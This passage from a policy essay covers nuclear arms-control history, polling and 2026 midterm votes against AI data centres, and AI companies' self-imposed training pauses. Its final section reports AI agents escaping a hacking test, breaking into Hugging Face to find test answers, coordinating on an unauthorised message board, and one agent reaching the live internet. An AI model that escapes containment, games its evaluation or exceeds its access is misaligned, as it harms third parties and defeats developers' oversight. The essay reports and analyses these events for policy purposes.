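Large arsenals make the threshold higher still, because damage does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads. A few hundred can destroy a country's main cities. If a tenth of a force of several thousand survives a first strike, it can do almost as much harm as the whole force, so striking first barely reduces the damage. American Polaris submarines, which began patrols in 1960 and were very hard to find at sea, could provide such a reserve, and the Soviet Union later built its own. Lobster's *Reflections on the ‘cult of the offensive’* credits survivable weapons with ending the 1950s dream of quick success in a pre-emptive war.

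Mutual deterrence was self-enforcing because each government had its own reasons not to attack, so neither had to trust the other or admit inspectors. The arms race did not upset the balance as long as both sides kept a force that could survive an attack, but it was very wasteful. The world's stock of warheads passed 50,000 before it began to fall.

A secure second strike removed most of the reason to start a war deliberately, but a mistaken launch could still have killed hundreds of millions of people. In *MAD Fiction*, Blair (2014) describes the picture of survivable forces under firm presidential control as a narrative "for public consumption". Missiles in fixed silos remained vulnerable, so both countries made plans to launch them on warning of an attack, which left leaders only minutes to decide. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and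 in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. Officers recognised both alarms as false.

### From the Cuban crisis to the agreements of 1972

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, close enough to hit American cities within minutes. President Kennedy blockaded the island and resisted Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, who wanted to attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The two leaders' letters had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. Neither side had to give up a weapon or a secret, so they did not quarrel over who should go first.

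The test ban of August 1963 avoided the old dispute over inspections in another way. Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests, but small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations with its own instruments. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also pushed governments towards the treaty, so backlash can help create stabilising agreements as well as break them.

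Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any. Washington and Moscow both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small, and neither had to give up any warheads immediately.

In 1972 they limited their own forces. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but allowed each missile to carry more warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two missile-defence sites. Limiting defences made sense because a good shield would stop many of the missiles that survived a first strike, and so bring back the motive to strike first. Each side could check the other's silos by satellite. Summerscales argues that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling gradually broke the deadlock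 over inspection. Routine inspections inside each other's missile bases began only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws on this period to argue that the United States and China should move rapidly to détente based on AI arms control. But the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles did not come until ten years after the Cuban crisis, and they depended on missile submarines and satellites that neither side had when Baruch spoke in 1946.

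### How long agreements lasted

| Agreement | In force | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| START | 1994–2009 | 15 | It expired on schedule |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired three years later |
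| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The United States withdrew, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |

The end date for the Iran deal is the American withdrawal, since the other parties tried to keep it going.

Only START ran its full course without a withdrawal or suspension. If New START counts only until 2023, the five agreements lasted about 90 years in total and four failed, a rate of about 4.4% a year. At that rate, an agreement has a 64% chance of lasting ten years. But with only four failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 11% a year, even if it is constant, so the chance of lasting ten years could be anywhere from 32% to 89%.

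The sample is also biased, because it contains only agreements that have ended. Adding the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both still in force, cuts the rate to 1.9% a year. The failures aren't independent either, since one American administration left both the Iran deal and the INF Treaty within 15 months. Forecasts of an AI deal based on treaty lifespans can therefore vary widely depending on which agreements are included.

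The individual histories are more useful than the average because they show that rivals can keep limits for decades, even through a shock as large as the collapse of the Soviet Union. The ABM and INF treaties both survived the collapse, and START came into force three years after it.

They also show that good verification is not enough, which supports Friedman's point about the limits of inspection. International inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits when President Trump abandoned a deal that his predecessor had made. All three American withdrawals were by presidents who had not signed the agreement, although the ABM Treaty had outlasted five earlier changes of president. The balance of power had often changed too. By 2019, for example, China, which had never joined the INF Treaty, had many missiles of the kind it banned.

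### Differences that matter for AI

Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to observe. The United States discovered the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles from the air, and satellites can photograph missile silos and record launches. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear technology also depends on specific materials found in only some parts of the world. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the computers are serving customers or training a more dangerous model. An AI agreement that relied only on outside observation would therefore cover much less than the treaties of 1963 and 1972 did. A broader agreement would require access to buildings, chips or records, and the parties would again have to decide who reveals what first.

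It is also unclear whether AI has anything like a secure second strike. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has a secure second strike, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A government that accepted a limit on warheads in 1972 could still destroy its rival, but one that accepted a limit on AI might be giving up much more if a small lead could grow into a decisive one.

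Finally, governments owned the nuclear arsenals. Congress put the American programme under a government commission in August 1946, during the Baruch negotiations, so a president who agreed to a limit did not have to persuade private owners to accept it. But private companies build and sell most advanced AI. A government that wanted to promise restraint to a rival would first need legal authority over its own companies, and would have to keep it through lawsuits and elections. Ferguson reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to voluntarily submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release.

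## Public opposition to AI in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Any limit on AI that an American president promises to a rival needs political support at home to last, and companies build AI in places where many voters live. AI policy played no part in the 2024 presidential election, according to McGuire's essay *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and the industry lost all but one of them. Most Americans had already disliked the pace of AI before then, but they had had few chances to vote on it.

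### Polls on the pace of AI

| Poll (2026) | What it asked about | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI in the United States | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | How AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | How AI is advancing | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Development of AI in the United States | 64% | 27% | 8% |

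These figures show a steady majority with no clear upward trend, although the polls differed in their wording and answer options. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% chose "not sure", and 75% of those who picked one of the other three answers said "too quickly". On a like-for-like basis, February's figure may therefore have been higher than September's. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had also barely changed since 2023.

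Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that more Americans than a year earlier expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, although more of them were using it. The share who thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was little changed, at 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) similarly found that about one adult in four used a chatbot every day and that more people expected AI to harm society than to help it.

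Party differences may have widened before the election. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September the figures were 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Because the figures come from different pollsters, they cannot establish a trend, but President Trump's opposition to a slowdown, which he argues would give China an advantage, could have influenced some Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China.

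Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### How data centres became the target

Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 by linking high utility bills to the demand that data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

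Opinion was still unsettled early in 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. By May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Some of the difference between the polls probably comes from the questions, since about a third of Politico's respondents took neither side, but it seems too large for wording alone to explain.

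Local groups acted on this opinion by blocking or delaying data center projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition and sells its detailed findings. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, which was still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch had started tracking in that period. By then there were 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

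Estimates for the rest of the year vary by source. The firm Relae counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026), and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion. Johnson gives a total of $271 million since 2024, which must be a misprint for billion. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives almost the same total for the first nine months of 2026 alone, so the trackers evidently define cancellations differently. Data Center Watch also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, and a developer who gives up on one county may build in the next.

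Local governments then began to act before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several cases. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal when it banned new data centres until the end of 2031 because of its limited water supply. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while officials wrote land-use rules.

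### The local votes of November 2026

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes the case and presents a tracker of 47 such ballot measures across the country. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote.

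Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, uses a narrower count of 41 measures, of which the industry's opponents won 40. The opponents' only loss in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects.

Lundry found that support for restrictions depended on how concrete the question was. Restrictions averaged 81% support in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all, and 79% in votes on a particular project. Procedural rules that did not mention data centres averaged 51%. A Stockton University poll in New Jersey found the same pattern: 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% in the state, and 65% in their own town. People may therefore vote heavily against a nearby data centre while being much less sure about a national ban.

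Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly on these measures, according to Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, whom Mills quotes. In focus groups, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some feared surveillance, and others asked why the country needed more data centres when Netflix and GPS already worked.

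### What the campaign money bought

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the industry network that wanted lighter regulation, had announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry side spent only $27.9 million by 6 November, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million. Some of that $44.4 million came from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the safety network.

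Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races it chose. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates, including one they both targeted, and all ten lost. Gage warns against reading much into this record, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

The safety network's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties. Its Democratic candidates won, and most of its Republican candidates lost. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry network, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by the safety network. Across all these races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did.

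### Did AI decide the midterms?

The Democrats took both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) presented the results as a revolt against the technology industry. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) drew a similar conclusion from exit polls, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) said that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), however, argued that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

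The polls can support either view, because they asked different things:

| Survey | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centres crucial? | about 25% |
| TrueDot | Were data centres the most important issue in your vote? | 3% |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? (AI) | 1% |

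Both low figures come from sources with a stake in the issue. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, and Cygnal is Buchanan's Republican polling firm. But TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points, so most of the 24-point difference must come from the wording. NBC asked people to rate an issue's importance, which, like TrueDot's first wording, encourages higher answers. Even so, AI ranked well behind corruption (90%), the cost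 of living (89%) and the war in Iran (74%).

The candidates' records on AI also do not settle whether the issue affected the results. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the next morning were "boosters". This does not show that their position hurt them, because Newsweek did not give the share of boosters among Republicans who were re-elected, and Republicans in Congress leaned towards data centres on average. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. But 62% of Republican voters also opposed having one in their community, and Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

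Data centres probably mattered most as part of the argument about prices. In the TrueDot survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about them, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI itself. Lundry argues that people can vote down a 200-acre campus next door, which they can't do with grocery prices. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections in August but lost to a challenger who promised to halt approvals.

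Politicians may respond to the apparent lesson of an election even if it is wrong. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, but Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less in future.

### Fear of job loss and the evidence

In a Quinnipiac poll, seven in ten Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and Gen Z adults were the most pessimistic. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who worried about careers they had just begun.

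The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

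The Canadian result suggests that a general slowdown explains some of the trouble. The Stanford and French studies partly account for a slowdown by comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but the comparison fails if the exposed occupations were also more sensitive to it. If AI is responsible, the French figures suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. Gen Z's pessimism would then be reasonable, while older workers would be worried about layoffs that have not yet happened on a large scale.

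The backlash against AI began before mass unemployment, and electricity bills did more to start it than layoffs did. Large job losses would add a grievance that local councils cannot settle by refusing a building permit for a data center. They could also make people less satisfied with democracy. Anelli and his co-authors found that people in Europe who were more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy, though this was a correlation, and robots replaced a much narrower range of work than AI might.

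### Does the backlash threaten the political order?

Leicht argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that rapid AI progress creates political energy that could lead to anything from mild grumbling to "luddite revolution", and that backlash movements could bring down even fairly stable governments. He is most concerned about countries that expect to lose out as others gain advanced AI.

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) compared countries that had civil wars or collapses of democracy between 1955 and 2003 with similar countries that stayed stable. Its model distinguished the two groups two years ahead with over 80% accuracy, using four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against minorities. Regime type was the strongest predictor. The risk was highest in partial democracies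 with factional politics, where elections matter but rival blocs treat each one as winner-takes-all. Their odds of instability were more than thirty times those of full autocracies.

A model with 80% accuracy can still give mostly false warnings when the event is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 countries are about to become unstable. A model that classifies 80% of each group correctly flags 16 of them, along with 196 of the 980 stable ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct.

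Applying the model to the United States is a stretch, although American politics is certainly factional. Whether the country is a partial democracy depends on how experts score it, and the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the scores, moved it below the threshold for democracy for 2020 and back above it for 2021. American infant mortality is far below the world average. The conflict variable requires civil war in at least four bordering states, and the United States borders only two. Most of the cases used to build the model were much poorer countries with younger institutions. The model also contains no measure of public opinion, unemployment or technology.

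Opposition to AI could raise the model's estimate of risk only by making politics more factional. So far it has cut across the parties more than most issues do, and opponents have mainly used petitions, council meetings and elections. Those channels worked for them, unlike the ones open to England's machine-breakers. For now, the opposition endangers policy much more than the political order, but distrust of politicians is a warning sign. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who named the data centres themselves. That group could grow if Congress or the courts overruled towns' votes.

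### Will for safety measures, or crude ones

Public opposition has already made the policy of leaving AI to private companies look short-lived. Barnett and Scher doubted that governments would keep to it once AI mattered to armies and economies, and voters have now given politicians another reason to intervene. McGuire calls near-zero federal regulation politically unsustainable, though he thinks the same of a "draconian pause".

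Hashim's reading is hopeful. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, and he thinks Trump might sign it after such a defeat. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* had also identified the months after the midterms as the best time to pass AI policy, before the next primaries end the opportunity.

The less hopeful reading is that the data-centre bans people voted on limit where companies put computers but do nothing to test the models that run on them. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If such growth stopped worldwide, less hardware would be available for a sudden intelligence explosion, which was Forethought's worry about a long pause. If it stopped only in the United States, China would catch up, and the next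 president would have a strong argument for reversing the restrictions. Many of the local moratoria also expire within 18 months unless officials renew them.

Leicht compares AI to nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. He fears "vengefully strict regulation" followed by swings in the other direction as political power changes hands. The nuclear case supports only the first of these fears, since the industry stayed small for decades. A backlash can lead to lasting restrictions even when it is poorly targeted.

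In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the Democrats to split over what to do with their majority, because many different kinds of Democrat won and voters will judge the results in 2028. Rules that both parties support would be more likely to survive that election, and large majorities of both parties' voters want AI kept under human control. The safety network had spent money on Republicans, hoping to build a bipartisan coalition. Of the five it supported whose results Gage lists, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

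## Company-led development and the AI agent incidents of 2026

American voters have begun to turn against the current arrangement, in which private companies decide what to build. Each company follows a safety policy it wrote itself, and state laws require the largest companies to publish that policy and report some accidents. This stage has no defined end, so it will last until a government replaces it or something goes badly wrong.

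Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the American companies building the most advanced models, known as frontier models, are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Between July and November 2026, a series of incidents tested whether companies in a close race would slow down when their systems misbehaved.

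### The case for leaving development to companies

The best-known defence of light regulation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products around it, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. This takes longest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and rules are already strict. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think society has time to find and fix failures industry by industry.

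Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes compete by cutting safety. American steamboat and meatpacking firms did so in the nineteenth century, until ordinary regulation made them bear more of the cost of their accidents. But they oppose emergency policy built on the prospect of superintelligence, especially restricting powerful models to a few developers, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping defences, so that no single failure is a disaster. However, their analysis excludes military AI, and AI's military value is one of Barnett and Scher's main reasons for doubting that governments will stay out.

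Winter and Bullock acknowledge in *Radical Optionality* that companies also have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophic failure, which would damage their reputations and invite regulation. They doubt that this is enough, because competition pushes companies to hurry and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

They propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet restricting much. Governments would collect information from companies, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, with little effect on innovation. A government would have wasted some money if the danger turned out to be small, but it would already have trained staff and legal powers if the danger turned out to be large.

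Others object to going further than this. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

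### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI announced that AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a test of their cybersecurity skills. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked the platform over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. California says the intrusion itself lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They had reached five customer datasets.

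The damage was small, but the incident shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption. The agents were still in testing, so there were no customers whose caution could have delayed the harm. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the economy much more than it limits what an unreleased model can do from inside the company building it.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI, on its own authority, stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. State officials were slower and could do less. A group of state attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*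 (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over information but not to stop a training run.

In a statement published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the signatories.

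### OpenAI's first pause

On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. Research on smaller models and work on products continued.

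No regulator had ordered any of this. The policy that OpenAI applied was one it had written, mostly in 2023, and was already rewriting.

Four days earlier, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if its safeguards were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. The company had also found three incidents of its own after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

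Anthropic's pause was therefore probably under way when it made the earlier statement, and OpenAI seems to have finished its two-week pause before announcing it. Each company could have been holding back while believing that the other was racing ahead, and neither could respond to restraint it didn't know about. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

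### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

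He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei could commit only Anthropic, and only to the first step. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree among themselves.

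OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed and promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Neither committed to slower progress. Other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

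Critics pointed to Amodei's interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked why the industry should police itself. A slowdown that keeps everyone in their current order does favour the leader, a problem that also hurt the Baruch Plan. But Amodei's interest in a slowdown is not evidence that he is wrong about the danger, and accepting inspectors with employee badges is a real sacrifice for a company with secrets to protect.

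### OpenAI's second pause

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent that should have been using a stored copy of the web found a way onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own defences to look for others. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

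This stop was broader than the one in August, and again the company alone decided to make it. No rival appears to have paused with it. The stop lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI chose both the conditions for resuming and the people who would judge whether it had met them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. This was the first government action that could compel a company to change. The suit relies on a state law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither law was written with AI in mind. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

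The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and other public material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

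The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI had probably spent much more than that, $4 million to $15 million, on computing just to investigate the break-in. The penalties could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, for instance by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. The most important demand is for binding orders, because a judge who granted them would be supervising how a private company tests its models.

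Lawsuits of this kind may have unwelcome side effects. If part of the offence is that a company didn't do what it promised, a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less. Other companies could conclude that publishing their incidents is risky.

### What the law requires and what is coming

When the agents broke into Hugging Face, California's SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months. It requires companies to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains. But SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody,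 so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it.

Enforcing even these duties is contentious. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it when releasing a coding model, and that OpenAI denied this.

Two more state laws take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) identifies three major proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

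| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
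| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | The shared federal powers, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | The shared powers, plus government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | The shared powers, plus evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

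The state laws would have changed little in July. New York's shorter deadline would have brought officials in sooner if the incident met the law's definition, but they would have had no power to halt the training. A requirement for approval before release would not have prevented the break-in either, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the incident. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the weak controls, and the developer would have to cover the losses of third parties like Hugging Face.

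The draft's weakness is its timing, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, a year after the period in which Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before that start date too. The delay supports Winter and Bullock's argument for building capacity early, because an agency that already had staff and testing methods could start much sooner.

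Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough and has called for technical testing of frontier models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he sets out principles for a federal law, including a limit on how fast AI can improve AI.

### The price of stopping alone

The employees who signed the July statement wrote that no single company could risk slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that does so alone could lose to its competitors.

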